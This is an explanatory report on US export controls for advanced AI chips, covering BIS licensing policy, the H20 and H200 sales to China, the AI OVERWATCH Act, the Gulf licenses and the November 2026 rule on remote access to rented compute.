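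BIS seems to have the stronger argument on the text. GAO had found that the Diffusion Rule was still law, so the regulations required a license for these sales throughout. BIS's position is weaker on notice, because for a year exporters had a public promise of non-enforcement with no stated exception. A company that relied on that promise would have a respectable defence. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers, a term it did not define, that they could keep using and servicing their equipment until further notice. Baker McKenzie reads this as relief from General Prohibition Ten, the EAR's ban on dealing in illegally exported goods. That reading suggests BIS was not sure that all the chips had been exported legally.

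The number of chips sold this way is unknown. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who put it in the hundreds of thousands, but Hawkins could not establish that any such sale took place. Individual government letters bound Nvidia and AMD and covered Chinese customers everywhere, so the gap in the rules could only have helped other sellers, chiefly the companies that assemble their chips into servers. Some suppliers had applied for licenses anyway, for example to ship to Alibaba in Malaysia, and Nvidia said that its partners had always behaved as though no loophole existed. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered servers and .z items as well as bare chips.

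A related question about foundries stayed open for longer. The presumption that an unvetted designer's advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a only matters if sending a 3A090.a item to the customer requires a license. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that, without the worldwide requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip belongs in 3A090.a and still ship it without a license to a front company in Singapore. BIS denied that this gap existed. Warren pointed out that BIS had first uploaded its June answers under a file name containing "fdd", for foundry due diligence, and then renamed the file. BIS may have prepared an answer about foundries and dropped it, but a file name is weak evidence.

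The November 2026 rule largely deals with Warren's example, because a foundry now needs a license to send such a chip to Singapore or Malaysia unless the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The rule does less about a front company in a country not on the list, where the foundry must still presume that the chip is controlled but needs a license only if it learns of Chinese ownership or a restricted use.

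### What the buyer will do with it

A chip below the performance limits in 3A090 may still need a license because of its intended use. The oldest such control for large clusters is in § 744.23, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in October 2022. It requires a license to supply many kinds of chips and computers if the seller knows they are for a "supercomputer" in Macau or a D:5 country.

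The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres, enough for roughly 400 server racks). By Nvidia's published figures, about 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay outside 3A090, is very slow at 64 bits, but about 4,500 of them reach the 32-bit threshold. A seller who knows that H20s are going into a Chinese cluster of that size that fits within the volume limit would therefore need a license under § 744.23, whatever the chip's own classification.

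The definition fits AI poorly. It counts the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use to model weather or nuclear explosions, while AI developers mostly work at 16 bits or fewer. A designer could avoid the definition by removing a chip's high-precision circuits, with little effect on AI customers, and an operator could avoid it by spreading its machines over a larger space. The control on remote access, § 744.24, uses TPP instead and applies to data centers anywhere in the world.

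Both controls depend on what the seller knows. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an investigator can infer it from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A company therefore cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask who the customer is.

A seller doesn't have to investigate every buyer, however. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who will not say what a product is for. A seller who sees one must look into it, and should hold the shipment or apply for a license if it remains unexplained. A seller who sees none can generally rely on what the customer says. This standard requires more than honest belief, but it is less strict than the rule for destinations, under which an unlicensed shipment to Shenzhen is a violation whatever the seller believed about the buyer.

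The ownership test's place in the regulations therefore matters in practice. In § 744.23 it was an end-user control, so a seller broke it only if it knew the buyer had a Chinese parent. In § 742.6 it became a destination control. BIS relied on § 742.6 in its May 2026 guidance, whereas Baker McKenzie described the effect of non-enforcement as a return to the older end-user control. A server maker deceived by a false ownership chart in 2025 could be in violation on BIS's reading, but probably not on Baker McKenzie's unless it had ignored warning signs. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, advise sellers to investigate the customer's corporate structure and headquarters either way.

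### A Malaysian order for Taiwanese servers

Suppose a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200s, from an assembler in Taiwan. The servers fall under 4A090.a because of the chips inside them. TSMC made those chips from a US design, using US equipment, so § 734.9(h) puts the order under US law even though no American company is a party to the sale. Shipping the servers from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a reexport, and the Taiwanese assembler has to apply for the license.

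Exporting the 800 B200s requires a US license because Malaysia is among the five countries and the buyer has no US parent. The export would need a license anyway because the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. The supercomputer control does not apply because Malaysia is not a D:5 country. But the chips have a combined TPP of 28.8 million, so the remote-access control may also require a license if the parent or another Chinese company is to use them. Malaysian law may require a permit as well.

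The answer has changed repeatedly, and it depends on who owns the Malaysian buyer.

| Date of shipment | Chinese parent | Malaysian parent | US parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | License needed | No license | No license |
| June 2025 | License needed according to BIS; others disagreed | Required on paper, not enforced | Required on paper, not enforced |
| June 2026 | License needed | Required on paper, not enforced | Required on paper, not enforced |
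| December 2026 | License needed | License needed | No license, if the seller reports |

The assembler is unlikely to get its license. The January 2026 rule keeps a presumption of denial for buyers outside China that have a Chinese parent (BIS, Federal Register, 2026). If the order were for weaker chips such as H200s, BIS could consider a sale to the parent in China case by case, but it would presume denial for the same sale to the subsidiary in Malaysia.

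Suppose the Chinese company hides its ownership behind a Malaysian nominee. Before November 2026, the assembler might have checked the paperwork, found no Chinese parent and shipped the servers without applying for a license. It now has to apply even if the paperwork shows a Malaysian owner, so BIS can examine the buyer before the servers ship. A smuggler could avoid that review by convincing the assembler that it was the subsidiary of a US company, and BIS would then learn of the sale only from the monthly report.

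## How licenses are decided, and the dispute over sales to China

BIS publishes a review policy for most controlled sales, so applicants know whether officials lean toward granting or refusing a license. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the item, the buyer and the use. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless something about the sale worries them.

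BIS reviews license applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days under a 1995 executive order to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a panel called the Operating Committee, and from there it can go as far as the President. The process should take no more than 90 days but can take much longer. In October 2023 BIS set a presumption of approval for most Middle Eastern buyers of AI chips, yet in 2024 large orders from the region waited for months while officials reviewed the security risk.

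For AI chips bound for China, President Trump has settled the main questions himself.

### The H20 and the 15% share

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send its H20 chip to China. No published review policy covered the H20, because the chip is too weak to fall under 3A090. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement began. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

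In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth magnets. BIS began issuing the licenses in August, on the unusual condition that Nvidia and AMD, which sells a comparable chip called the MI308, give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

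In its quarterly report that month, Nvidia said officials expected 15% or more of H20 revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and the Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the three months to late October, so a 15% share would be only about $7.5 million.

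### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and that the government would take 25%. The licensing rule BIS published five weeks later contains nothing about the 25%.

The rule moved some applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Besides staying under the limits on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second), the chip must travel to China or Macau from the United States. The route matters as much as the chip:

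| Sale | Review policy since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to a buyer in Shenzhen | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| H200 from Taiwan to the same buyer | Presumption of denial |
| H200 from the United States to the buyer's Malaysian subsidiary | Presumption of denial |
| H200 from the United States to Russia | Presumption of denial |
| B200 from anywhere to Shenzhen | Presumption of denial |

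An exporter that wants case-by-case review must make nine certifications, several of which protect American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the exporter to show that the sale will not delay any US order, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips. An American company waiting for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, could therefore count against a sale of H200s. The exporter must also show that the Chinese order will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US users. BIS makes an allowance for "normal lead times", which could weaken the test considerably, because a customer who waits nine months for a chip has not been delayed if nine months is the normal wait.

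The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, measured in TPP. If American customers had received 900,000 H200s, Nvidia could send up to 450,000 to China. The count runs from the product's launch, so the allowance doesn't shrink when American buyers move on to newer chips. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero. BIS's summary of the rule also limits it to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, but the amended regulations do not include that limit.

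The remaining conditions concern the buyer and its customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List will get remote access to them. The exporter must also describe the physical security of the buyer's site and the checks the buyer makes on its customers, and name every intended remote user that is located, or has its ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other countries. That list might be short for a small developer, but for a Chinese cloud company it would include nearly all the customers the company meant to serve.

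If the buyer rents out capacity, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition forbids them from publishing the weights of a model trained on rented H200s.

The US laboratory that tests each shipment chooses its own sample and must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters that use it until they find another.

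An exporter can use its own records to prove that it meets the conditions on supply and volume, but it relies largely on the Chinese buyer's word for the others. BIS promises to confirm the certifications "routinely", but checking a chip's bandwidth in an American laboratory is much easier than finding out who is logged in to a data center in China.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year, reasoning that companies apply more often when refusal is not the default. The Export Control Reform Act keeps applications confidential, so public evidence about them comes mostly from company statements and press reports.

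The first obstacle was China, where customs officers were told in mid-January 2026 not to let H200s in, according to Reuters. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. On 25 February, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them, and Kress did not know whether China would let any in.

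Six weeks after the rule took effect, Washington had licensed a few chips and Nvidia had made no sales. The US policy has not changed since. In early December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) still described Washington as allowing H200s into China case by case.

### Whether the government may take a share

The Constitution's export clause forbids the federal government to tax exports. The Supreme Court applies this ban strictly, and held in *United States v. IBM* (1996) that even a tax that does not single out exports may not be applied to goods on their way abroad. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge of 0.125% on the value of exported cargo. The government may charge exporters a fee for a service if the fee bears some relation to that service, and the Court found that a percentage of the cargo's value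 did not. The 15% share is also a percentage of value, at 120 times the rate of the harbor charge.

Another problem is that the Export Control Reform Act bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application.

In August 2025 the White House press secretary said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality of the arrangement. If the 15% payment was a condition of the licenses, it was probably unlawful. The companies' agreement to pay is a weak defense, because the export clause limits what the government may do whether or not the exporter objects, and the ban on fees makes no exception for willing applicants. It is also hard to call a payment voluntary if the company cannot trade without it.

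The government chose a different method for the H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but the January rule's conditions on route and testing mean it must enter the United States before it can go to China. The importer then pays a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Trump proclaimed the tariff on 14 January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. The government normally refunds most of the duty on goods that leave the country again, but the proclamation rules out a refund, so the government keeps $7,500 on an H200 declared at $30,000.

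The government can therefore answer that it is taxing an import, which the Constitution allows. It can also cite *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the President use section 232 to charge license fees on imported oil. The Court's February 2026 decision against many of Trump's other tariffs concerned a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and did not affect section 232.

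The best evidence against the government is how it drew up the tariff. The proclamation covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which describes the H200. A second pair of ranges, a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200, describes AMD's MI325X. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so most of the chips still covered are passing through on their way to China. A court that looked at the tariff's effect could well call it an export tax that the government collects early, and might ask how importing a chip just for a test threatens national security.

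The tariff is still much easier to defend than the 15% share was. A challenge would also need a plaintiff. The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue, and they depend on the same government for their licenses.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defense bill

The presumption of denial for Blackwell chips is only a regulation, so BIS could relax it as it did for the H200. Many members of Congress want to take away BIS's power to do so.

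Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, as the administration was preparing to license H200s. The bill would cover any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that Mast copied the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send each proposed license to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. But the President could veto the resolution, so opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale in this way.

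The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which the Republican Jim Banks introduced in April with Elizabeth Warren among the co-sponsors, was stricter. It divided data-center chips into two classes, and BIS would have to refuse every license for the "restricted" class. A chip was restricted if it had a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a performance density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200, with a density of about 19.4, meets neither test, but the B200 is restricted. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the bill used limits close to those of 3A090, so Nvidia could not have avoided the restriction by designing a new chip with a TPP just under 21,000.

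The other class, "covered" chips, included everything in 3A090 and also any data-center processor with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. This definition would have written a rule for the H20 into law. Before licensing a covered chip for a Chinese buyer, BIS would have had to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice and certify, among other things, that the sale would not help China's military or reduce the US lead in installed computing power. The bill would have canceled every existing license for these chips and frozen new ones until the Commerce Department delivered a national AI strategy.

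By July the permanent ban had become temporary. The version that Banks placed in the Senate's annual defense bill would prohibit sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). For weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale would not reduce US supply, break the end-use rules or give unauthorized parties remote access. These conditions are much the same as those in the January rule, and Banks's office describes the measure as putting that rule into law.

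Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members try to attach bills to it that might fail alone. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier Banks measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. The House passed its version of this year's act by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes the Democratic opposition in both chambers to the war in Iran.

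The chip measures survived in the final text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed on 3 December, shortly before a hearing at which senators questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three chip bills in the act: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that the text bans exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and orders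 the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access.

The bill was not yet law on 9 December. The House could vote on it within days, and then the Senate would have to pass it and the President sign it. If Congress enacts it this month and the 18 months run from that date, the ban will last until about June 2028. BIS could still license H200s.

Opposition comes from both the United States and China. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) asked Congress to leave such provisions out of the NDAA and to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. When the Senate took up the measures in July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had called them a threat to global supply chains.

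### Dependence or scarce computing power

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also build on its software, which makes it hard for them to switch. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Without those sales, supporters argue, Chinese customers will fund Huawei's next chip and help it fix its software, and Huawei can later compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

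This argument is weakened by the fact that the Chinese government knows it too. China discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had licensed it, and at first blocked the H200 at customs. A government trying to avoid dependence will probably ration foreign chips, allowing enough imports to keep its AI companies competitive while steering other orders to Huawei. American sales would then do little to slow Huawei down. The question was still open in April 2026, when a Senate bill called for a strategy that had to determine whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips.

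Opponents of sales point to how little computing power China can make for itself. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates were higher, and Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.

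Huawei's published figures for the 910C imply a TPP of about 12,000, so 400,000 H200s would supply as much computing power as roughly 530,000 of Huawei's chips. That is more than two and a half times Kessler's figure for a year's production, and nearly as much as the whole 2026 plan. A sale well within the January rule's volume cap could therefore nearly double the computing power China would get in a year from its leading chipmaker alone.

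Chinese developers have described chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. American customers also want more accelerators than they can get, and FDD Action argues that they should not have to wait behind buyers in hostile countries. The January rule reflects this argument, at least in its wording.

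In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's known AI clusters in March 2025, and China had 15%. Yet Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average. Supporters of sales can say that the controls have cost American companies a large market and delayed Chinese developers by only a few months. Opponents reply that Chinese developers stayed close partly by using chips they had stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad, and that they would have caught up if they had had more chips.

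Opponents of the sales have the stronger case, at least for the H200. The gap in computing power is large and well documented, and H200 sales would narrow it immediately. Any increase in China's dependence on American chips is speculative and would require Beijing's cooperation. A seven-month lag does show that a shortage of chips has not kept China from building strong models, but it is weaker evidence of how many people or military systems China can run them for, which also takes a great many chips.

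The two sides disagree partly about values as much as evidence. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Someone who shares that view will want proof that a sale is safe, while someone who sees chips as a market that America leads will want proof that a ban works.

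### The Gulf licenses

In the Gulf, the Trump administration has used licenses to bargain for investment and security guarantees. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework that, according to press reports, could bring the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centers there. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in the United States, and US officials tied the first licenses to that investment.

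Microsoft disclosed that licenses issued in September 2025 let it ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to its data centers in the Emirates. Two months later, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. These are Blackwell chips, which BIS presumptively denies to any Chinese buyer. The department said both companies must meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the licenses.

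## Renting instead of buying: export control of remote access

A Chinese company that cannot get a license to buy Nvidia's B200 may still be able to rent one. Until November 2026, US export law generally allowed this. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan wrote in May that such rentals were legal even if the data center was in the United States.

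### Why renting was not an export

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS added that the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality, and that if the customer takes the results abroad, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer is the main beneficiary of the results.

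The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) later applied the same reasoning to online stores where customers run programs on the provider's servers instead of downloading them. Under the opinion, a foreign government could use restricted encryption software on a US server without a license because the software never left the server.

The 2009 letter had limits that matter now. Under § 744.6 of the EAR, an American may not provide a service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles. BIS also said that if it had allowed a computer to be exported on condition that certain people not use it, the condition still applied after the computer became part of a cloud. One license exception, for example, barred nationals of Iran, Cuba and three other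 countries from using computers exported under it, in person or over a network.

BIS was already controlling remote use in 2009, by attaching conditions to the hardware. It dropped those conditions only where a cloud spread its work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. In 2026 BIS avoided this problem by counting the total capacity that a data center supplies to certain customers.

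### How much Chinese companies rent

Public estimates of how much compute China rents are rough. The Substrate's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wide range, with about 670,000 H100-equivalents as the likely figure if press reports are accurate. That is about two-fifths of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this much rented capacity would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

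Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate a higher rented amount, about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total for China, including Western cloud capacity, of about 2.7 million. If 1 million of those are rented, renting supplies more than a third of the country's AI compute. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the work that Chinese AI companies do and got 2.8 million. This only weakly supports the first estimate, because the second analyst had already seen the 2.7 million figure and describes the method as involving more guesswork.

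Tan doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter much, and argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt a leading model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest American models of 2026, but INF Tech had considerably more computing power than the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

### Guidance in 2025 and a bill in Congress

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. It warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a license if the supplier knew that the provider would train models for such a company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered providers that already had the chips, and Americans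 who helped with the training. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the statement relied on the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR, which apply to dangerous uses of any item.

The statement created no new license requirement. A provider could still rent chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary chatbot, unless it knew of a military or weapons use. Few providers would know of such a use because, as Tan notes, they generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

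The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register went further in its conditions on remote users, but those conditions applied only to chips sold to China and Macau, not to chips in Indonesia or Japan.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access itself, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version, sponsored by the Republican Mike Lawler, on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Congress Docket records that the bill reached the Senate the next day.

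Republican David McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a separate Senate bill with two colleagues in December 2025. It was still in the Banking Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Its text differs a good deal from the House bill's.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
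| To what | Any item under US jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| By what means | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure, such as processors and storage |
| Risk the Commerce Secretary must find | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | Permanent | Ends after 10 years |

The House wording comes from the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and the Senate wording from a 2025 bill of the same name. Neither bill bans any rental by itself; BIS would still have to write rules. IAPS thinks the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow, because a Chinese company could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only data and a model design. IAPS also warns that the House wording seems to cover finished software, so BIS could use it to control who may use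 an American AI model.

Neither bill was law in early December, though the remote-access provision that McGuire describes in the defense bill might have some of the same effect. The administration had already acted without waiting for Congress.

### What § 744.24 requires

The new control has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the text.

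The license requirement applies when a supplier knows that its items will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, everything in 4A090, the related .z products, and associated software and technology. Nvidia's H20 falls outside 3A090, so a data center in Japan could rent 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company without triggering this control, even though their combined TPP is 23.7 million.

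The knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction and uses the ordinary EAR meaning of "knowledge". An exporter that ships to a Tokyo operator with no Chinese customers, and no sign of future ones, does not need a license under § 744.24. But the Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. This inquiry is broader than the license requirement. For example, a data center is supposed to find out about a 20% Chinese shareholding, even though a stake of that size does not normally make a Chinese company the ultimate parent.

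**Significant compute.** The limit is 12 million TPP in total. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 H100s stay under the limit and 758 exceed it by 656 TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

Nvidia's customers usually buy these chips in servers of eight, so in practice the limit is 94 H100 servers or 41 B200 servers. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be more than 45 times the limit.

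The limit applies to computing speed, and Morrison Foerster's account of it mentions no minimum period. If there is none, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day puts its provider over the limit, while one that rents 757 for five years does not, even though it gets about 1,400 times as many chip-hours. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer with 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months if it used the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

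Even so, the limit is low compared with what Chinese companies now rent. They would have to spread 670,000 H100-equivalents over almost 900 data centers to keep each one under the limit.

**Linked data centers.** BIS counts data centers as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's workload between them. Large cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

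The definition is less clear if the customer makes the connection. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and use its own software to divide a training run among them. No operator has linked its data center to anyone else's, and each may be unaware of the other nine. The connections between sites would probably be too slow for some kinds of training, but developers are getting better at working around this limit. If BIS wants the definition to cover this arrangement, it will probably have to say so explicitly.

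The control covers compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, even through a middleman. If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 H100s from a data center and passes the access on to a company in Shenzhen, the data center is indirectly providing access to that company. Tencent's arrangement in Japan would still need to be examined even if an intermediary had signed the contract.

The limits of indirect access are less clear. Suppose a Chinese bank pays an American developer to answer questions with a model running in Singapore. The bank uses the chips in a sense, but it cannot choose what they run. The same doubt arises if a Singaporean developer trains a model for a Chinese client and hands over the finished weights. The word "for" seems to cover the second example better than the first. BIS could settle both cases by saying whether buying a model's answers counts as access to computing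 power.

BIS applies the term "ultimate parent" to remote access, as it does to sales, without defining it. A joint venture with Chinese and Malaysian owners is therefore no easier to classify when it rents computing power than when it buys chips. Misclassifying a tenant may be more expensive, though, because a data center can have hundreds of tenants and their owners can change.

Morrison Foerster explains that a license is required when a data center later takes on covered customers, whether or not the company that now holds the chips took part in the original sale. A license is also required if a foreign manufacturer has built the chip into a larger product, because the de minimis exemption does not apply.

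**Commercial recommender systems.** BIS exempts the systems that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers, because it says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption could be very large. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and is also a leading Chinese developer of AI models. An H100 that ranks videos can also be used to train a chatbot. A data center that relies on the exemption would want customers to promise by contract how they will use the chips, and would want some way to check, but most providers say they do not look at customers' work.

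BIS reviews applications to rent out chips case by case, which for the most powerful chips is more generous than its policy on sales. Its default is to refuse to let a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buy B200s, but it will weigh the merits if an independent data center asks to rent them to the same subsidiary. One justification is that a data center can cut off a tenant's access, while nobody can recover a chip once it is in China.

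Data centers that were already providing significant compute to covered customers before publication must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. An application takes up to 90 days even when BIS and the other departments keep to their timetable, so an operator that waited until December to apply may miss the deadline. Contracts in Southeast Asia often run for five to seven years, according to Tan, so some operators could lose most of the income they expected when they bought the chips.

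### Three tenants

Suppose a data center in Osaka rents 600 H100s to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. Their combined TPP is 9.5 million, so the data center needs no license under § 744.24 if neither it nor any linked site has other covered customers. It could add 157 chips without exceeding the limit. But if it replaced the H100s at the end of their life with 600 B200s, the total would rise to 21.6 million, and the supplier of the new chips would need a license if it knew about the tenant.

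Now suppose the data center has two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each. Each uses 6.3 million TPP, and together they use 12.7 million. Whether the data center needs a license depends on whether BIS adds tenants together. BIS's preamble doesn't settle this, because it describes access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Adding them is the safer reading and probably the right one. The limit is an aggregate, and Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to a data center or a group of linked ones. Also, if BIS counted each tenant separately, twenty Chinese companies could share a site with 15,000 H100s.

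On that reading, the Osaka data center could serve the first tenant without a license but would need one before giving the second tenant more than 357 chips. The first tenant's 400 chips would then count toward a total that requires a license, even though that tenant did nothing to trigger the requirement. It is less clear whether the license would have to cover both tenants or only the second.

For the last case, suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s for three years, and in the second year a Beijing company buys the start-up. The chips stay where they are, running the same programs under the same contract, but from the day of the purchase the data center is providing 15.8 million TPP to a company whose ultimate parent is in China. BIS would presumably call this a change of end use and require a license. The 90-day period would not help, because it is only for services that already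 had covered customers before the rule.

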